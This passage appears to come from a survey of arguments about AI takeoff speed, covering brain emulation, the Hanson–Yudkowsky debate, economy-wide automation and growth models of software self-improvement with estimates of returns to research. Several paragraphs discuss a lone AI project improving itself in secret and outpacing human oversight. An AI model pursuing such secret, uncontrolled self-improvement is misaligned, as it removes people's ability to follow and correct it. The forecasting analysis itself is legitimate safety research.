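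Suppose the project has enough computers to run ten emulated engineers at normal speed, and they learn to run an emulation on a thousandth of the computing power each one needs now. The same machines can then run 10,000 engineers, or 100 engineers who think 100 times faster than people do. In the second case, a rival one calendar year behind is 100 working years behind. The project has good reason to use its emulations itself instead of selling them, so the reactions of customers and regulators no longer determine how fast it advances.

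Shulman's scenario is more local than Hanson's and could be faster. Unlike the researchers in most stories about rapid research, the engineers would be improving software that they could test on the spot, without waiting for crystals to grow or factories to open. But they would speed up only as long as there were more efficiency gains to find, and Hanson expected the easy ones to run out quickly. If efficiency rose a thousandfold in a month and then stopped rising, the leader would have a large staff but no runaway growth. Ten thousand copies of a few engineers would also tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

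The order in which the technologies arrive also matters. If computing power comes last, the first emulation will be slow and expensive, and others will have time to prepare. If translation comes last, computers will already be cheap, and the first successful emulation could immediately be copied to make thousands of workers. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, argued that technologies usually improve gradually, but emulation is more like stealing a finished design, where half-finished tools yield nothing. This is a good reason to take a sudden jump seriously, though it need not come as a surprise, because the builders would presumably emulate worms, insects and mice first.

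### Max More's objection

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly become drastically more intelligent. An emulation is an obvious test of this doubt because it is at human level by design. Vinge partly shared the doubt. He liked uploading, but he expected its simplest form to give only weak superhumanity. The uploads would not become much greater "within themselves", though "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist".

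Yudkowsky replied to More in *Singularity Analysis* that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond a human, because it would also have a computer's speed and memory. However, he had in mind an AI that could perceive and rewrite its own code, and an emulation would be less able to do that at first. It can run fast, save its state and copy itself, but its program is traced from a network of neurons that nobody designed, and it understands that network no better than people understand their own brains.

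He also believed that giving more neurons to an ability would improve it considerably, though he admitted that this was a personal conviction that needed to be tested by experiment. He didn't know whether he could make himself superhuman if he were able to reprogram his own neurons, and he expected that he would cripple himself by accident before he got far. An emulation could at least restore a saved copy after a bad change, but it would still have to find changes that helped.

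A change that people can no longer follow or steer is enough for a Singularity. It doesn't require a mind of a higher kind, though More's objection is reasonable if that is the goal. A thousand emulated researchers running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year, and each would finish a year's work in less than four days. No human committee could keep up, even if none of the emulations was more intelligent than the person it was copied from.

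### Maps of worms, flies and mice

Nobody has yet emulated even a worm to this standard. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. Biologists published the first map of its connections in 1986, after 15 years of work, and have since made about ten more. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, links 136 of the neurons to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Researchers have also trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and used them to predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. They would need recordings from some 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes ahead.

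Koene's problem arises even in the worm, the simplest animal that researchers have tried to emulate, because its wiring is an incomplete guide to what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the others respond. The signals often didn't follow the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. No worm model includes neuropeptides, one important class of these chemicals. Two genetically identical worms can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much that matters.

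For larger brains, the maps themselves are still mostly missing:

- The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. Researchers have complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain with its nerve cord, and models based on such maps have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming.
- The mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.
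- The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest map is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

Cost is one obstacle to mapping a whole brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traced neurons by hand another $7–21 billion. Software now makes far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect checking to cost about as much as imaging for samples of a cubic millimetre. Recording the activity of a living brain is harder to scale up. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole mammal brains out of reach for the foreseeable future. They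 hope to learn the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, then apply them to maps of larger brains.

In early 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had gone further and uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and controls a virtual fly in a physics simulator. The company says the fly produces several behaviours. Philip Shiu, one of the five authors of the 2025 report, holds shares in Eon, which is a reason to seek an independent assessment.

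Two weeks later, other researchers showed how misleading such a demonstration can be. They connected a neural network based on a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body, and it could control that body too. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the hybrid shows the pitfalls of using deep learning to model biology, because training can produce lifelike movement from the wrong brain. Eon says its model relies on brain data instead of such training, so the hybrid does not refute its claim. But a lifelike video is not enough to show that a model works as the animal's brain does. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies, and see whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

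Even a perfect emulation of a fly's brain would be far from an emulation of a scientist's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute, describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

### Is an emulation necessary or sufficient?

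A fast takeoff does not require emulation. The argument for emulation relies on the research a copied researcher could do, and any other machine that did the same research would have the same effect. Emulation was especially attractive because nobody knew how to build such a machine without copying a brain. AI companies have since made a great deal of progress without copying one, and their systems may well be able to do this research before anyone has scanned a whole mouse brain.

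A single emulation would not be enough either. If it ran at human speed on several thousand chips, it would add only one researcher, at great expense. A fast takeoff would require emulations that were cheap enough to copy by the thousand, fast enough to outpace human teams, and based on people with a wide enough range of skills. Under those conditions, a fast takeoff in capability seems likely as long as extra research effort keeps producing large improvements. Physical output would also depend on how quickly the emulations could expand the factories that make their chips.

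## The case that only a whole economy can improve this fast

A seed AI and a team of emulated engineers would both depend on other people for chips, electricity and tools. Hanson saw this dependence as a strong reason to doubt that any small group could far outpace the rest of the world. He argued that people are rich and inventive because they specialise and trade, so a great speed-up should come from the world economy as a whole. This section uses "takeoff" for a rise in capability and "economic growth" for a rise in physical output.

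Hanson thought that change could be fast. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he expected machine intelligence to transform the economy more dramatically than farming or industry had. Ten years earlier, he had described two modes of growth in an essay whose abstract appears in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. People's impatience limits the return on investment in the slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits investment in the fast mode. He thought past trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, or perhaps sooner with the right technology.

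### Dreams of autarky

Hanson (1999) argued in *Dreams of Autarky*, a post to the Extropians list that he expanded in 2001, that futurists keep imagining autarky, or self-sufficiency, without noticing. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and for most of human history a small tribe could do the same. In the last few centuries people have come to specialise and trade, first across a town, then a region, then the world. Specialists who work near one another are far better at improving their specialty, and this gain vastly outweighs the cost of moving goods so far. Hanson suspected that human minds had not caught up with this change, so people still picture the ideal community as a self-sufficient tribe, and futurists picture their machines the same way.

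One of Hanson's examples was a nanotechnology factory that could make anything from a design and a few simple chemicals. By his figures, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of economic output, and the physical equipment for it about 5 per cent. Control over individual atoms would directly lower only the cost of the equipment. To replace the rest of manufacturing, the factory would also have to work out how to build each new design, check the quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without human help. Hanson thought this would take AI far more advanced than any that existed. He had raised a similar objection in 1996. When another member of the list expected nanotechnology to make local production cheaper than transport, Hanson replied that companies also have to invent products, market them and retool for them.

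Another example was a program that could pass for a person in conversation. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build such a program. Language models have contradicted this prediction, because a single model can converse, translate and write code. But the way they are produced fits his general picture well, because they learn from the writing of millions of people and run on chips from a worldwide industry.

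What Hanson called a local singularity is a sudden series of technical advances that lets one small group outgrow everyone else. He argued that this would require an area of technology with two unusual properties:

- progress in the area depends only on advances within it, which a small group can keep producing at will
- great progress in this area alone is enough to let the group take over the world.

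He knew of no technology that fitted this description. Computer chips, for example, keep getting harder to shrink, and the industry still makes progress because a richer world can spend more on the problem. He also pointed out that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

A fast Singularity requires self-contained progress, because an AI that has to wait for other people's discoveries can advance only as fast as they make them. The group doesn't need to be able to take over the world.

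Hanson accepted that self-sufficiency without trade is physically possible, but objected that it is uneconomical. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead. This is a good argument against an AI that cuts itself off from the world, but a seed AI can buy chips and read published research like any company. To rule out a local takeoff, Hanson has to show that an AI that trades still can't improve much faster than its trading partners.

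In 1999 Yudkowsky and Hanson nearly agreed on how large a group a sudden takeover would require. Yudkowsky expected it to take at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country. He thought a small laboratory could do it only if AI could already do part of the design work when someone built the first molecular assembler. Hanson called this "fair enough" and used it in revising the essay. Yudkowsky also thought that even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if it could get past security and cause small explosions in exactly the right places, but Hanson thought this vastly underestimated the problem.

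### Engelbart and the company that improves its own tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

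The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. By 1968 his team had publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

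Engelbart's failure is evidence against the idea that good tools automatically produce runaway improvement. It is weaker evidence about AI, because his tools helped people think and write but did not do the research for them.

Yudkowsky accepted the main premise. He calculated that if a company makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by just 0.5 per cent. Engelbart depended on other companies for his chips and electricity, so he could not improve either. Yudkowsky concluded that for a sudden local takeoff, a group must control as much as possible of the process that produces its progress. He thought an AI that understood AI theory could do this, since it would be improving the thing that made the improvements.

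Hanson replied that feedback of this kind is common. For example, better transport allows larger markets and more specialised businesses, including some that improve transport. Economies contain many such loops, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth, with only rare jumps to a faster rate. He thought an AI's loop would have to be much stronger than everything that slowed it down.

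By the end of the debate, Hanson considered locality the main point of disagreement. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts and pieces of knowledge it contains. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share it, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a lone project would need a series of powerful insights into architecture. Even twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it only about a million times (2²⁰), which he thought far too little to overtake the world. He was again judging whether a project could take over, but a millionfold improvement at AI research within a year would surely be a fast takeoff in capability.

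### Private advances and public knowledge

Companies don't have to share as much as they take. Yudkowsky suggested that one participant could leave a trading arrangement and keep its new discoveries secret while still following everyone else's open work. Hanson's community of toolmakers would then be helping a rival.

Secret advances give a company a lead, but they don't by themselves let it break away. Suppose public research makes everyone's AI 50 per cent better each year, and one company secretly adds a further 10 per cent a year. After five years, the public research has made everyone's AI 7.6 times better, while the company is only 1.6 times ahead of its rivals. It breaks away only if its secret advances help it make the next ones faster. So secrecy matters most for a company whose own AI does a large part of its research.

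Secrets are also hard to keep. Hanson noted that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping something secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before.

Even a takeoff spread over the whole economy might not include people. Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing improvements with emulated humans, and far more trouble with biological ones. In an economy of fast AIs, he thought, humanity would be "like a country that no one can invest in". A reader in *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later discussion of the same post, similarly argued that an AI that needed faster partners could copy itself more easily than it could bring humans up to speed. If so, Hanson's argument covers how widely the gains would spread among machines and their owners, but not whether people could follow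 what was happening.

### Hall's investment argument

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall turned the case for trade into a calculation. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), taken from a 2008 conference paper, he treated a self-improving AI as an investor. Like any company, it has to decide how much of its income to spend on improving itself and where that money will do the most good. Hall assumed it could reinvest 10 per cent, about a thousand times the share of resources that society was putting into improving AI.

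He estimated that about 30,000 Americans worked in fields related to the study of the mind. He assumed that together they improved AI as fast as chips were improving, which his figures put at about 60 per cent a year. An AI equal to one researcher would contribute one part in 30,000 of that:

0.6 ÷ 30,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002 per cent a year.

So an AI of human ability that worked only on itself would hardly improve. It would improve much faster by working as an accountant and spending its wages on new computers. If it were good at designing hardware, it would do better to sell its designs and buy better software. It would be unlikely to become self-sufficient later, because chip companies would be improving too, with the help of the same kind of AI. Hall thought this would hold even if the AI reinvested everything and 300 researchers could do the work of 30,000.

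This argument is convincing for one AI of roughly human ability. But a company could run many copies, and Hall considered that case too. He imagined all 30,000 researchers handing over their jobs to AIs and using their salaries to rent servers. Falling hardware prices and better software would each add about 60 per cent a year. The AIs' capacity would grow about 3.3-fold each year, and after ten years they would do the work of some 5 billion people. Hall called this an upper bound, because in practice returns would diminish and the slowest part of the technology would hold back the rest.

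The bound depends on an assumption that conflicts with Hall's first calculation. To find what one AI could do, he gave each researcher an equal share of the progress, so twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But his second calculation keeps the rate of progress the same while the research force grows more than 160,000-fold. If software progress had instead risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the calculated research force would have become infinite in about fourteen months, even with hardware improving at its old rate. Neither assumption is realistic. As in the 1998 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the answer depends on how much faster technology improves when research effort grows.

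Buying hardware, as Hall advises, also does little to slow an AI that has plenty of other ways to improve. Suppose its suppliers increase its hardware by 60 per cent in a year, while its software becomes twice as efficient every month. By the end of the year, the hardware has made it 1.6 times as powerful and the software 4,096 times as powerful. Slow suppliers hold the AI back only once the software gains run out, or if finding them takes more chips than it can get. Some suppliers are also very fast. A company can rent existing computers within minutes, although new chip factories take years to build.

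*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later statement of Hanson's views, goes further and denies that a superintelligence would need trade at all. Hanson had objected there that a sudden takeoff would require one AI project to keep all others from using its key innovation, and then to manage enormous problems of internal coordination. The reply argues that a superintelligence could create its own highly productive economy from scratch. One commenter answered that this can't explain the early growth, because the AI has such powers only after it has outgrown all the others. This is a fair criticism, but an AI might still trade for as long as it needed to and stop later.

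### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed a version of Hanson's view in which no single AI improves itself. Engineers build AI systems through a series of tasks, such as gathering data, choosing a design, training and testing. As they automate more of these tasks, AI technology speeds up its own development. Drexler expected the result to be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do limited jobs, including developing new services. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could.

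Drexler's proposal removes the need for a seed AI that acts as one mind. But it doesn't necessarily rule out a small, fast, local takeoff, because one company could run all the services for developing AI in its own data centres.

Yudkowsky objected to a similar picture in 2008. He doubted that an AI could do biological research as people do without abilities that would also let it learn many other jobs. He compared a collection of narrow experts to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. The development of language models partly supports his view, since companies train one broad model and then adapt it to many jobs. But they usually sell the results as limited services, much as Drexler expected.

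### Automating the whole economy

In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that people overestimate how much economic growth comes from deliberate research. Much of that growth comes from giving workers more equipment and from what companies learn by doing their ordinary work. They also argued that research involves much more than abstract reasoning. An AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too, so AI would probably spread widely through the economy before it fully automated research.

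Growth could still be very fast on this view. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that if AI could replace human workers across most of the economy, it was plausible that growth would be about ten times faster than today, because factories could then produce workers as well as machines, as in Hanson's emulation economy. Erdil and Besiroglu did not think the evidence justified high confidence. They and Barnett later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy, so all three now have a commercial interest in this view.

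The argument is stronger for physical output than for AI capability. Most of the money may well come from automating ordinary jobs, but AI software could still improve quickly without that automation. AI software research is also unusual because researchers do nearly all of it on computers. An AI might learn to do it without being able to run a chemistry laboratory or manage a building site, though it would still need computing power for its experiments.

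### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economy to change much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for electricity. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories and the work done in them.

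Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that slow adoption can hold back capability. Much of the knowledge a job requires is not written down, so developers can find out what an AI is missing only by using it in real workplaces. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or driving, they have to do this cautiously. An AI developed entirely in a laboratory might therefore excel at tests but still be unable to do many jobs.

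This is a serious obstacle to a rapid rise in physical output, though new companies could avoid some of it by designing their work around AI from the start. It is a weaker obstacle to a takeoff that begins in AI research, because an AI company is the first user of its own systems and can try a new training method without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. If the method works, the company can use the improved AI in its next experiment.

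## Can AI software improve itself rapidly on fixed hardware?

A software feedback loop occurs when an AI company repeatedly uses its improved AI to find better AI algorithms while the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. Better AI can speed up the loop, but improvements also become harder to find, so the loop may instead die away. In this section, takeoff means a rise in capability, and software efficiency means how much a given amount of computing achieves. If a new training method needs half as much computing to produce an equally capable model, efficiency has doubled.

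### From the 1998 calculation to a growth model

In Yudkowsky's 1998 illustration, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Hanson objected that adding researchers had not shortened hardware's doubling time.

Hanson also could not tell whose thinking the calculation in the posts by Finney and colleagues was supposed to count. If it was everyone's, he pointed out, humanity had grown greatly during the long period when computer hardware wasn't improving at all. If it was only hardware researchers' thinking, he doubted that a crowd of them in 1700 could have done much to speed up hardware progress. Sullivan noted that such a loop already existed, because engineers used each generation of chips to design and simulate the next. He expected it to keep producing exponential growth and saw no reason for it to become explosive.

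A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 can express both sides of this argument. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. Economists usually expect it to be below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the same researchers' rate of progress to about 71% of what it was.

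If A stands for computer speed, Yudkowsky's series follows from λ = 1 and β = 0. Twice as much thinking then makes progress twice as fast, and further progress doesn't get harder. Hanson's evidence suggests that β was above zero for hardware, since a growing research workforce would otherwise have shortened the doubling time. But it doesn't show that a feedback loop would slow down. If the number of chip researchers doubles every eight years while chip speed doubles every two, each doubling of research input yields four doublings of speed. With returns that high, a loop in which the chips did the research would keep accelerating, even though hiring more people had never shortened the doubling time.

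The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In Jones's model, with steadily growing input, r equals λ/β. A human research staff grows only as fast as companies can hire, but when software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Research input L then rises in proportion to efficiency A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). So progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

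The table works this out for two values of β.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on speed of twice as many AI researchers | × 1.52 | × 1.52 |
| Effect on speed of harder problems, per doubling | × 0.71 | × 0.59 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes 8 months | 5 years | 11 years |
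| Time for ten doublings if the first takes 0.8 months | 6 months | 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The efficiency of language model software has recently doubled roughly every eight months. Starting from that pace, ten doublings take five years even if progress accelerates. A fast takeoff therefore needs a sudden increase in research effort at the start, even if r is above 1. If the increase is large enough, even an r of 0.8 gives a thousandfold gain in little more than a year. When λ is 0.6, research effort has to rise about 46-fold for the first doubling to take a tenth as long.

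In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will soon be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They thought the first AI systems able to do this work could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months on the same computers.

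If r is 1.2, efficiency in the model also becomes infinite after a finite time, as speed did in the 1998 calculation. Real software has limits, so the formula can only describe progress before software gets near them.

### When research also needs experiments

So far the model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training AI systems, and on fixed hardware they can't train many more than before. A huge staff of AI researchers might spend most of its time waiting for results.

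Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent this by combining labour, L, and computing for experiments, K, into a single research input, R. If both count equally, the formula is

R = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and K stays there because the hardware is fixed. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1 and the formula reduces to R = 2/(1 + 1/L), so R stays below 2 however large L becomes.

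| Labour, compared with the start | Research input if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

This greatly affects the speed of a takeoff. In the favourable case from before, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a large AI staff could complete ten doublings in six months when labour was the only input. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double the research input, so progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast and the first doubling takes 5.3 months instead of eight. After that, the input can't rise but improvements keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten take about 33 years.

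The ceiling can be high even when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original research input, though a thousand times the labour would raise the input only about 17-fold. A loop could produce a large spurt of progress before the ceiling held it back.

Whitfill and Wu were interested in growth that keeps accelerating. In the notation used here, they found that this requires:

- r above 1, if σ is above 1
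- λ, multiplied by labour's weight in the formula, to be larger than β, if σ is exactly 1 (with equal weights, r must be above 2)
- β below zero, if σ is below 1.

If β were below zero, each discovery would make the next one easier to find, and a constant staff of human researchers could start an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu thought this implausible.

Nobody can determine the value of σ by reasoning alone. More thought can reduce the computing needed, because good researchers choose experiments carefully and learn a lot from small ones. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so someone eventually has to test it at large scale.

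Forethought saw a plausible way around the shortage, because better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a training run needs half as much computing as before, the same chips can do twice as many runs. Whitfill and Wu noted that this gain disappears if researchers have to test their ideas on models almost as good as the company's best. Better algorithms improve the best models too, so the test models also have to be better. Each test then uses as much computing as before, and the number of tests stays the same. Better algorithms therefore allow more useful experiments only to the extent that results from weaker models predict results in the best ones.

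Each new generation of AI could also take months to train, as Forethought accepted. A company can use better algorithms to shorten training, but it can't use the same gain to improve the model. Suppose training takes four months and efficiency has risen 16-fold. The company could reproduce its old model in about a week, train a model with 16 times the effective computing power in four months, or train one with four times as much in one month. So it can still progress faster than before, but only by accepting a smaller improvement in each model.

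### Two opposite estimates of substitutability

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They combined estimates of staff numbers, pay and computing used for training with the price of renting chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

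On this measure σ was 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, instead of the raw amount of computing. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Computing took a growing share of companies' spending as it became cheaper, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share on something that is becoming more expensive, they probably can't easily do without it.

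Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version based on raw computing, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and it did. They had to assume that every company used one third as much computing for research as for training in every year. In the version based on large experiments, this assumption makes the number of experiments constant, so the data contain no real change in the quantity that matters most. Whitfill and Wu warned that the estimate from this version in particular could be badly wrong.

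### What past software progress suggests about r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five areas of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers improve it by testing one change at a time. They converted gains in playing strength into gains in speed, and used the number of tests per day as the research input. For the other areas, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people who had published on the subject.

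| Area | Period | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

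The ranges in the last four rows are 90 per cent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. That estimate is based on a rough doubling time of two years, which Erdil and colleagues took from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. Erdil and colleagues called their conclusions tentative because a single average rate isn't enough to test whether the model fits.

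The chess data also show that estimating r by dividing one growth rate by another can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of about 2.4. The more careful estimate is only a third of that. Division is reliable only when both quantities have been growing steadily for some time.

In a similar analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, used an r of about 1.25, taken from estimates by Erdil and colleagues, and allowed for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the strength of diminishing returns.

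These results make accelerating software progress a serious possibility. However, researchers have also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from that extra computing power, estimates of r that count only researchers are too high. Erdil and colleagues listed this among the ways to misjudge the research input. It matters a great deal here because a company with fixed hardware would not have the extra computing power.

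For the whole United States economy, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, much lower than their estimate for any kind of software. The comparison is shaky, because their statistical test could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on American productivity. If the gap is real, software is unusually well suited to a feedback loop, which weakens Hanson's case for expecting AI to behave like the rest of the economy.

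### A calculation from September 2026

The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, because twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked instead how much more research companies get done when their models improve. In their calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if

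return to research × gain in research effort from better models × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. The return to research is the same ratio as r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments have each been roughly tripling every year.

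They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling the computing power used for training has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect. On that assumption, progress accelerates only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, which means that doubling efficiency must at least double the amount of research done.

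They compared this threshold with productivity gains at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI was making engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, which is too little to meet the threshold.

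Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, while research effort includes computing for experiments. Both points suggest that the true gain per point is lower. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If engineers had made the whole fourfold gain over the last eight points, the gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

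The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms for the first and largest stage of training improve threefold a year. They also cite estimates of 2.5-fold for that stage at the scale of the largest models, and of tenfold for all stages together. If research input still triples every year, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
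|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| Threefold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough for acceleration. This probably overstates the case, because research input has also been growing faster. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, published estimates of a single quantity differ enough to change the answer.

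Research spending provides another check. Older data suggest that one point on the index is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more computing for running AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even using the 30 per cent figure, total effort would rise by 15 per cent only if that share were more than half. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. OpenAI's report is consistent with that, because a share of computing that has just grown 100-fold can't have started above 1 per cent.

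Cunningham and colleagues also describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had AI agents work on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and the returns on it fell much more slowly. The agents' results suggest that running today's agents for longer can't replace a human research staff, but they are weak evidence about research in general because they came from a single run on a problem that many people had already worked on.

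### Why the data cannot yet decide

Staff and computing have grown at similar rates, so we can't tell from the records which of them produced the progress. Suppose that staff, computing and software efficiency all triple every year. The return on both inputs together is then 1, but on fixed hardware only labour can grow. The effect of growing labour alone depends on σ, which measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If research has the same mix and σ is 1, labour accounts for only a third of the return, and the loop dies away. If σ is well above 1, labour can account for nearly all of the return, and the loop is close to the threshold. Past growth at these rates is compatible with both cases.

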